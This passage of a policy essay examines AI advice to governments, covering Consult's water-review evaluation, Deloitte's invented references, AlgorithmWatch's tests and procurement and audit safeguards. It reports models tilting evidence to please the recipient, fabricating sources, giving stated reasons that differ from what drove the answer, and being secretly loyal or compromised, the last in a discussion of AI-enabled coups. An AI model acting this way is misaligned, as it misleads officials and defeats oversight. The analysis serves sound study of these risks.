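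Still, nobody has shown how large this tilt was. Because Lavingia published a version of the prompt, researchers could run it on the same contracts with and without the added corrections and count how many more the corrected version flagged. Contracting experts with no stake in the result would then have to judge whether the extra contracts were unnecessary. If so, the corrections improved the tool, but if the extra contracts were mostly for things like ceiling lifts, the tool conflicted with the department's stated aim of sparing services that veterans need.

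### Deloitte's report in Australia

The consulting firm Deloitte used AI to help prepare a report for an Australian government department. The report contained invented references, and the firm later refunded part of its fee. The department had bought advice from a firm, so its officials may not have known that a language model had contributed to it.

Readers can look up references, so this error was also easy to check. It provides little evidence about the other conditions. If a consultant reached the recommendation first and then asked a model for supporting sources, removing the false sources corrects the damage. But if the model also suggested the recommendation, correcting every footnote doesn't remove its influence. Telling these possibilities apart would require the firm's prompts and successive drafts, along with a record of what the department did because of the report.

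### Consult and the British water review

The Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the water industry in England and Wales, received more than 50,000 responses to its call for evidence in 2025. According to government figures that Stokel-Walker reports, Consult sorted them into themes in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results.

Consult uses a language model to propose themes for each question, such as "bills are too high". Officials can edit or remove these themes and add others. The model then assigns each response to one or more of the approved themes, and policy staff see the results on a dashboard.

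Twenty-two hours for 50,000 responses is about 1.6 seconds per response, which is too little time to read them all. At one minute per response, the experts could have checked about 1,320, or 2.6% of the total.

A random sample of that size is large enough to estimate how often Consult assigns the wrong theme. If 20% of the sampled responses had a wrong theme, the true rate would very likely be between 18% and 22%. But the sample would probably miss rare arguments. If only five of the 50,000 responses pointed out that a proposal would leave a certain type of reservoir without a safety inspector, the sample would have only about a one in eight chance of including any of them.

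The published evaluations use the F1 score to measure how closely Consult's theme labels match those chosen by human reviewers. The score is twice the number of matching labels divided by the total number of labels assigned by Consult and the reviewers. For example, if Consult assigns 10 labels, reviewers assign 12, and 8 match, the score is 2 × 8/(10 + 12) = 0.73. A score of 1 means the two sets of labels are identical.

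According to DSIT's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult's labels for the water responses scored 0.79 for agreement with one group of reviewers and 0.82 with another, while the two groups scored 0.74 with each other. These scores are good evidence that Consult sorts responses about as well as people do.

The government also publicised a less useful comparison. According to MLex's *UK govt AI tool accelerated decision to abolish water regulator* (2025), Consult agreed with one or both groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. Matching either of two groups is easier than matching one. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a response mentions bills, any answer must match one of the groups when they disagree. A coin toss would therefore match at least one group in all of the 45% of cases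 where they disagreed and half of the 55% where they agreed, or 72.5% of the time. If the figures instead compare whole lists of themes, a match by chance would be much rarer and 83% would be more impressive.

Consult had earlier sorted about 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. The Incubator for AI's *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (2026) gives an F1 score of 0.76 and states that reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of responses. The reviewers apparently started from Consult's labels and corrected them. Reviewers who work this way may leave doubtful labels that they would not have chosen themselves, which would raise the score. The Department for Transport avoided this problem with a similar tool by also running a blind evaluation.

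Although the Scottish reviewers changed the themes for 40% of responses, their final ranking of themes was nearly identical to Consult's. This is some evidence about dependence, because it suggests that human analysts would have given ministers much the same ranking. It doesn't show what ministers would have done with a different one. The Incubator for AI describes these rankings as the key driver of policy recommendations, so an error large enough to change them could matter a great deal.

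Officials can also miss what they need to know even when the ranking is correct. One engineer who explains why a proposal would contaminate drinking water may deserve more attention than 5,000 people who complain about bills. Consult could correctly file her response under "water quality", and the reviewers could agree, without anyone noticing her argument. If the model didn't propose a theme for an argument and officials didn't add one, reviewers who checked responses only against the approved list might not notice that the theme was missing.

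Checking whether Consult sorts responses correctly also doesn't show who wrote them. Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Stokel-Walker that the harder problem is preventing people from gaming consultations. A lobbying group could use AI to write 10,000 different letters against a water regulation. Even if Consult sorted every letter correctly, the count would mislead officials about how many people opposed the regulation.

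The government said that Consult had sped up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator. Consult may not have changed the decision, but the F1 scores and the 22 hours of checks cannot show whether the commission would have given different advice after reading the responses by hand. The evaluations contain no evidence that Consult favours one outcome. However, the unit that built the tool also evaluated it, so an outside test would be more convincing.

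### The German digital minister's chatbot

Consult has published evaluations, but when ministers privately ask chatbots for advice, outsiders may not be able to confirm that they received any. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* (2026), by AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group based in Germany and Switzerland, examined this kind of use in Germany, Switzerland and Britain.

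Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often uses AI chatbots, especially Claude, for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. He gives the chatbot unorganised ideas, asks it to arrange them and add two or three more, thinks about the answer and repeats the process, usually four or five times.

AlgorithmWatch used Germany's freedom of information law to request the AI prompts a German minister had entered in his official capacity. His ministry replied that he had not used AI chatbots as minister. The research ministry gave a similar answer about its minister, Dorothee Bär. The group also requested the prompts of the chancellor, Friedrich Merz, who had publicly praised an AI tool's suggestions for a pension law, including their specific wording. It sent that request in January, and the Chancellery had not replied when the group published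 its summary.

Wildberger and his ministry could both be telling the truth if the ministry considers his chatbot sessions personal. But a minister who organises his thoughts about digital policy is doing part of his job, whichever device or account he uses. If the ministry doesn't count those sessions, its answer doesn't show whether they influenced policy.

Without the missing records, no one can estimate how much Wildberger's decisions depended on the chatbot. Suppose he enters three ideas for a digital identity card and the chatbot adds two more. If he adopts one of the chatbot's ideas, his decision depends on it, but if he adopts one of his own, the chatbot may only have reordered his notes. An investigator would need his original ideas, the chatbot's replies and the final policy to tell which happened, and the interview includes none of them.

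Prompts alone would not show whether AI advice changed a decision. In Britain, *New Scientist* obtained seven questions that Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT, including why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. These questions show only what he wanted to know. The government rejected later requests for broader lists of prompts as "vexatious".

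A match between a policy and a chatbot's answer is also weak evidence that the chatbot influenced the policy. In April 2025, the Trump administration announced tariffs that observers could reproduce with a simple formula. Several chatbots gave the same formula when people asked how to solve trade deficits. Officials may have got it from a chatbot, but it is simple enough that they may have thought of it themselves. AlgorithmWatch accepts that nobody can prove a chatbot influenced the tariffs.

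The group also tested how small changes in a prompt affect a model's advice. In one example, a model had to answer emails about AI regulation from the offices of two German politicians and state which position the evidence better supported. It told the office of the centre-left Saskia Esken that the evidence favoured strong regulation, but told the office of the centre-right Merz that it favoured caution about sweeping regulation. It expressed medium confidence both times.

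AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician, but the emails also differed in that Esken's office wrote that it supported strong regulation, while Merz's office wrote that it was worried about it. The model was also instructed to be "maximally helpful" to each recipient. It may have responded to the stated opinions, not the names. A cleaner test would send identical emails under both names, then send both opinions under the same name.

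The result is worrying even if the opinions alone caused it. Both emails asked for an evidence-based answer that acknowledged uncertainty, and the evidence about regulation doesn't change with the reader's opinion.

A model rated an argument for nuclear power in Switzerland on a scale from 0 to 1. It gave the argument 0.78 when the prompt attributed it to an economic research institute, and 0.58 when the prompt attributed it to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The unexpected source lowered the rating, perhaps because the model treated the attribution as probably false. People, by contrast, often find an argument more persuasive when it comes from someone who would normally disagree with it.

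These tests were small, and AlgorithmWatch presents them as examples, not estimates of how often the problem occurs. Similar changes sometimes had no effect, and the model sometimes detected that the prompt called for an answer supporting a particular assumption. The group wrote the prompts itself because it could not obtain real ones. The tests therefore show that a model's interpretation of the evidence can change to suit its audience, but not that this has happened in a minister's office.

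### Why known failures are mostly easy to check

None of the five cases demonstrates a conflict of objective. The Veterans Affairs prompt is partial evidence of a tilt, but nobody has measured the tilt or its effect on the cancellations.

The failures that became public mostly involved errors that people could check: a match that never took place, contract values that contradicted public databases, and references that did not exist. Each was visible in a single document. A recommendation can be tilted without containing a false statement, and an official may need hundreds of comparisons to detect the tilt. Most known failures would therefore be simple errors even if tilted advice were just as common.

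Suppose AI advice to a government contains 100 invented facts and 100 tilted recommendations in a year. If people discover half of the invented facts but only 2% of the tilted recommendations, then 50 of the 52 publicly known failures, or about 96%, will be invented facts, although the two problems are equally common.

Even an error that is easy to spot usually becomes public only if someone has a reason to look. The Home Affairs Committee does not ordinarily examine the operational decisions of individual police forces, but it examined this one because the ban had become a national controversy. If the police had used Copilot to assess an obscure club, an invented match might have gone unnoticed. In the Veterans Affairs case, a source gave reporters the code and its results. One of the reporters, Brandon Roberts, told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that the results let the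 team see where the tool had gone wrong.

Departments also have more reason to announce that a tool performed well than that it performed badly. The British government, for example, publicised Consult's results in a press release that called the tool "ground-breaking". The known cases therefore include failures that were easy to find and successes that someone wanted to advertise, but probably too few examples of ordinary advice that was slightly wrong and nobody questioned.

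Tilted advice may still be rare, because the known cases are very weak evidence of how often AI advice to governments has a conflict of objective. In the example above, the public would hear of 50 invented facts whether there were no tilted recommendations or 100, and even with 100 it would hear of only two of them. If, as Niu suggests, digital administrations absorb their failures before the public sees them, the known cases are even less informative.

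## Safeguards known from human advisers and how they apply to AI

Ministers took advice under all four conditions long before they had AI. A civil servant who has worked on rivers for twenty years knows far more about floods than a new minister. The minister usually approves her recommendation and seldom has time to ask anyone outside the department to check it. He may not notice that she favours the kind of flood wall she has spent her career building. Consultants may hope to win the next contract, and lobbyists openly work for someone else. Governments take such advice every day, usually without disaster. One could therefore argue that the four conditions apply to advice in general and give no special reason to distrust AI.

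The conditions that make AI advice risky can also arise with human advisers, and they justify refusing AI advice only if a ministry would do better without it. But governments have developed safeguards against bad advice over generations, and they designed them for human advisers. Whether AI advice is riskier than human advice therefore depends partly on how well those safeguards work on a model.

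### The cost of refusing useful advice

Refusing a biased adviser's advice can do harm. In the illustrative model, an official who knows little about the right flood budget does much better by following an adviser that recommends £200 million too much than by deciding alone. A rule against biased advisers would deny him that benefit, although it would protect him from one that recommended £800 million too much.

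In the trial with Los Angeles caseworkers, the most accurate chatbots greatly improved the caseworkers' answers. An agency that banned chatbots this accurate would lose that improvement.

Officials may refuse AI advice too often because mistakes it causes attract more blame than mistakes it could have prevented. A newspaper may report that a family lost a benefit because a chatbot invented a rule, but if the family loses the benefit because a tired caseworker forgot a rule, the mistake looks ordinary and nobody asks whether a chatbot would have prevented it.

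### What changes when the adviser is an AI

When departments hire their own consultants, some of the consultants' prejudices offset one another, but departments that all use one AI model may get advice with the same bias. The people who are supposed to scrutinise those departments also use the same models. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, congressional offices mostly use the same commercial products as the public, while federal agencies have agreements for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A member of Congress might therefore question a flood plan with help from the model that drafted it. Sharing a model also has an advantage, since a supplier that corrects a fault can correct it in every department at once.

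A civil servant who misleads a minister can lose her job, and an engineer whose wall collapses may be sued. When the advice comes from an AI model, any penalty has to fall on the model's supplier or on the official who used it.

Concern for their careers does not always make human advisers honest, however. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory experiment by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, found that advisers who wanted a reputation for being well informed were more likely to report truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain. If everyone puts the chance of a flood at 5%, a junior forecaster who sees a weak sign of one has a reason to keep quiet, because she may look incompetent if she reports it and no flood comes. An AI adviser has no such reason, although training that rewards approval could also teach it to repeat what people expect.

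A second opinion is also much faster to get from AI. A ministry might wait months for a second consultant's report, but it can ask another model the same afternoon. Its staff can also test whether a town's name affects the advice by asking a model the same question a thousand times and changing only the name, which a civil servant would notice by the second version.

### Which condition each safeguard acts on

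| Safeguard | Condition it mainly acts on | Difficulty with an AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Competing advisers | Independent verification | Different models may share errors and tilts |
| Disclosure of interests | Conflict of objective | A supplier can't disclose a tilt it doesn't know about |
| In-house expertise | Information advantage, verification and dependence | Staff may lose their skill if the AI does the work |
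| Duties to give reasons | Independent verification | The stated reasons may not be what produced the answer |
| Audit | Verification and conflict of objective | Auditors need access to the model as well as its answers |
| Legislative scrutiny | Conflict of objective, especially within the executive | Legislators may lack records and use the same models |

In-house expertise is the only safeguard that directly reduces dependence on advisers, because officials who can work out an answer themselves have less need to adopt someone else's. Moving civil servants between posts stops a minister from relying on one person for years, much as the caps and memory resets discussed earlier would limit reliance on a chatbot.

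Disclosure lets an official adjust for a conflict of interest but does not remove it. A consultant can declare that her firm builds flood walls, but the minister still has to estimate how much that affects her advice. The supplier of an AI model may not know which way the model's advice is biased, and so may be unable to disclose it.

### How cross-checking can make experts credible

*Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou, 2021) proves that two experts can both report honestly even when either alone would have a reason to mislead. In the model, the experts choose what to investigate, privately see the results and send messages to a decision-maker. As in Crawford and Sobel's model, the messages are cheap talk.

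Suppose two advisers know that the right flood budget is £1 billion, but each would like the minister to spend £240 million more. The minister asks both for a figure and spends the lower of the two. An adviser who reports £1.24 billion while the other reports £1 billion gains nothing, because the minister still spends £1 billion. Reporting £900 million would reduce the budget, which neither adviser wants. Each therefore does best by telling the truth as long as the other does. The minister can then learn the exact figure, whereas a single adviser with the same bias could credibly tell him only "low" or "high".

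This works because the advisers have the same information, so any difference between their reports proves that someone has lied. The minister doesn't know who lied, so he needs a response that neither adviser could gain from provoking. Atakan and colleagues prove that such a response always exists if the advisers want the same thing and have chosen the investigation that suits them best. One also exists if the second adviser's aims lie between the first's and the minister's, as when the first wants to spend £240 million too much and the second £100 million too much. The lower-figure rule fails if one adviser wants to spend too little, because that adviser could lower the budget by reporting a smaller number.

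The second expert must also not know what the first has said. Atakan and colleagues cite earlier work by Krishna and Morgan in which full honesty was possible when experts reported at the same time but not when they reported in turn.

Honest reports may still tell the decision-maker little, because the experts choose what to investigate. In one of the paper's examples, a claim has a 45% chance of being true, and the experts choose a study that changes this to either 30% or 60%. They report the result honestly, but they would not do so for a study that settled the question, because it would lead to the decisions they like least. In another example with the same probabilities, the decision-maker gains nothing from the experts' favourite study, but she could gain from a more informative one that they would also report honestly. Another possible outcome in the model is that the experts' messages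 are meaningless and she ignores them.

### Whether two AI models meet the assumptions

Two copies of one model can have the same information if a ministry gives them the same documents. But the proof relies on one expert having no reason to lie when the other is honest. If training gave both copies the same bias, and both recommend £1.24 billion when the right budget is £1 billion, a minister who trusts their agreement will spend £240 million too much.

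Models from different companies are more likely to have different tilts, but they also share errors, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. The prospect of exposure stops a human adviser from exaggerating because she foresees what the minister will do, but it may have no effect on a model, which didn't choose the tilt it acquired in training. In the earlier test of language models in Crawford and Sobel's game, telling models to maximise their own scores barely changed how much they exaggerated. Comparing two models may therefore reveal a tilt, but there is little reason to expect it to prevent one.

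Honest models will also disagree by chance. If two models' figures are independent and normally distributed around the right answer, with a standard deviation of £100 million, the lower figure will be about £56 million too low on average. So the rule of taking the lower figure, which keeps strategic advisers honest, would make the minister underspend.

A ministry faces a trade-off when it chooses a second adviser. If both advisers have the same information, lies are easier to detect, because honest advisers should agree. But they are also more likely to make the same honest mistakes, which are easier to detect when the advisers have different information. To use both checks, the ministry could, for example, give two companies' models the same river records and compare their interpretations, then ask an engineer to check the records against separate surveys.

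### Buying from several providers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems, including military ones, from several independent providers. If one provider's systems were secretly loyal to someone, other providers' systems might detect or resist them. The report mainly concerns AI far more capable than the systems of 2025.

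The benefit of having more than one AI provider depends on how a government uses them. Suppose each of two providers independently has a 5% chance of supplying a compromised model. The chance that both models are compromised is 0.25%, but the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 9.75%. If a ministry asks both models every important question and investigates disagreements, it has a good chance of noticing a single compromised model. If it gives one model to half its departments and the other to the rest, it limits how many departments a single compromised model can affect, but makes it more likely that some department uses a compromised model.

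American agencies can already buy models from several companies, but they may not compare the models' answers. Forethought recommends using several providers and supports this with arguments about possible coups, but no trial appears to have tested whether it improves advice to officials.

### American rules on disclosure and neutrality

In July 2025, President Trump issued the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It set out two principles, that the language models agencies buy should be truthful and that they should be ideologically neutral. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, turned these principles into purchasing rules that December.

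Vendors must give agencies enough information to judge whether a model complies, according to Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025). The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) explains that a vendor that didn't develop the model may have to disclose the filters and instructions it has added. This disclosure is the closest equivalent to a consultant's declaration of interests. In October 2026, the Pentagon issued standard contract language to enforce the same principles.

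The rules have several gaps. Hickok (2026), in the legal publication Lawfare, criticises them for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) leaves national security systems to other policies. GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* reports that the neutrality principle concerns political judgements that developers encode intentionally. A model that favours expensive property because of the reports in its training data could therefore meet that standard.

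The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, has its own contract clause, in effect since 19 October 2026. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) describes how the final version replaced the "unbiased AI principles" with a duty to make reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity. The government may test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend a model at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The clause does not require the government to test. If a contract is terminated for cause, the clause caps the contractor's liability for the cost of shutting down the system at 25% of the affected order. This payment would not compensate people harmed by decisions based on the system's advice.

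The GSA clause is too new to have shown any effect. No evaluation appears to have measured whether the OMB rules made models' advice to officials less slanted.

### Human oversight and in-house testing

How an American agency describes an AI system's role often determines whether it must oversee the system. The Department of Homeland Security forbids its staff to rely solely on AI output for arrests or denials of benefits, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. An officer who reads an AI recommendation and one other document does not rely solely on the AI, even if the recommendation determines what he does. The department now requires human oversight only for "high-impact" uses, in which the output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. An AI summary that leaves out the best option might not count as a principal basis.

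Federal recruitment raises the same problem. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) describes guidance under which AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably does not require stricter risk management. But a system that supports a recruiter by summarising 500 applications may determine which ones she reads carefully.

The European Union's AI Act sets more detailed rules for uses it classes as high-risk, such as assessing who is eligible for public benefits. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias and override their output. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The list of high-risk uses probably doesn't cover a minister asking a general chatbot how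 large a flood budget should be.

No study appears to have shown that the EU duties improve officials' decisions. Awareness of bias may not be enough, since participants who noticed the political bias in the earlier city budget experiment were no less influenced by it. Overseers who also have their own expertise and sources can do more, because they can find out the right answer.

Britain has put more emphasis on expertise. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) said that government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own models. The AI Security Institute, a government body with more than 100 technical specialists, tests leading models before their release, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The companies know more than the government about how their models behave, and this expertise narrows the gap.

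The statement covers cyber attacks and AI agents that exceed their instructions, but not slanted advice to ministers. Its only evidence of results comes from cyber security, where two pilot programmes used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the code of 18 departments. The institute could also use its early access to run paired prompts on policy questions, but the statement includes no plan to do so.

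### Reasons, records and audit

Governments often require officials to give reasons so that courts, legislators and citizens can check their decisions. An AI adviser can supply reasons instantly, and a reader can check the facts in them. But those reasons are weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer. In one case, Claude adjusted its estimate of giraffe spots while stating that it was ignoring a bet. The GSA clause requires suppliers to summarize a system's recorded steps but not to explain the model's internal reasoning, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*.

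A conversation with a chatbot is easier to record than one in a corridor, but governments do not always keep the record. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* tells American agencies that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. AI output may become one if, for example, an agency relies on it in a decision. Even then, the agency may be able to destroy it once it is no longer needed or a later version exists. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports that AI use for "personal convenience" is exempt from the retention rules. If an official asks a chatbot for options and writes her own memo about one of them, the agency may keep the memo but not the list she chose from.

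A complete record also doesn't make the advice right. *Policy-as-Skill* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a system that records the evidence, policy version and reasons for review behind each answer. In a test on 600 invented policy tasks, the system had to decide whether something was forbidden, allowed under conditions or in need of human review. Its records were complete, but it gave the right answer only 53.8% of the time. Always answering "needs review" would have been right 45.3% of the time. A version without the audit checks scored 53.3%, so the checks made almost no difference to accuracy. The model was small, so a stronger one might score much higher, and one expert wrote the reference answers.

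*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues that AI could make agencies easier to scrutinise. Governments need experts to deal with complex problems, but expertise makes their decisions hard for outsiders to follow. For example, to change one number in its air quality standard for fine particles, the American government took three years, processed 700,000 comments and published a 200-page explanation. A court or a member of Congress could use AI to search such a record, translate technical passages and identify the assumptions that matter most.

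Caputo proposes three legal changes. Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system's purpose, versions and test results. An important enough update to a model would count as a change to the rule the model applies and require a new legal process. Courts would defer to an agency only if it had properly audited its AI systems, not simply because it claimed expertise.

The dossier would supply much of what investigators lacked in the cases described earlier. But a court that used the same model as the agency might miss the same errors, and deference to audits would give agencies a reason to choose lenient auditors. The proposal is a legal argument, and no government appears to have tested all of it.

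### When the government benefits from the tilt

Most of these safeguards assume that the government wants to find bias in the advice. Suppose a model consistently overstates how many homes a government's flood programme has protected. Ministers like the figures, officials gain nothing by questioning them, and the supplier wants to keep its contract.

Such a tilt can arise without anyone ordering it, as the Foundation for American Innovation points out, but officials with enough access to test a model's behaviour could also use that access to shape it. The commentary cites a precedent from the pandemic, when Biden administration officials pressed social media companies to remove posts they considered misinformation. Two courts found that this was probably unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed their rulings because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, without deciding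 whether the pressure was lawful.

An AI company can lose government business by disagreeing with the government. After a dispute over how the military could use Anthropic's models, the Trump administration designated the company a supply chain risk, and GSA removed Anthropic from its contract programmes, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). GSA's first draft of the clause then required suppliers to permit any "lawful Government purpose", a condition Anthropic had objected to. The dispute was about permitted uses and is not evidence that any company biased its models' advice, but it gives other suppliers a reason to avoid displeasing the government.

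A government that decides what counts as bias can also make a model more biased, even if every correction is justified. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a source of ideological bias. Suppose a model gives ten answers that unfairly oppose the government's policies and ten that unfairly support them. If officials report only the first ten and the supplier corrects them, the model will favour the government. The corrections to the Veterans Affairs prompt were one-sided in the same way.

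Current American rules do little about this. The GSA clause requires suppliers to disclose changes they made to a model for a foreign government, but MeriTalk's account mentions no such duty for changes requested by American officials. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that the clause also overrides any conflicting terms of service from the supplier. Forethought hopes such terms will help prevent partisan use of government AI. It concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, though it expects some to be harder to remove than others.

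The chief AI officer at the Department of Homeland Security can waive any requirement of the department's AI policy, including its prohibitions, if the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy. In FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, objected that waivers need no independent review, notice to Congress or expiry date.

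An evaluator outside the executive would have more reason to look for a tilt in the government's favour. Such independence has become more important in the United States since June 2026, when, as Caputo describes, the Supreme Court ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. The head of an evaluation agency inside the executive could now lose the job for reporting a tilt that helps the president. GAO answers to Congress, which is why the Foundation for American Innovation suggests it for this work. But GAO can only recommend that a department stop using a model, and a Congress controlled by the president's party might not want to hear the finding.

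Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the executive, but the National Audit Office reports to Parliament and could examine how departments test AI advice. It would need technical staff or outside help to test the models itself.

Independent researchers can start testing without waiting for legislation, because they can buy access to the commercial models that legislators use. The Foundation for American Innovation suggests that AI companies might welcome these tests. If an official asked a company to secretly bias its models, the company could reply that outsiders regularly test them and would probably find the bias. That reply would be more convincing for a general political slant, which paired prompts can reveal, than for a hidden loyalty, which is harder to find by questioning a model.
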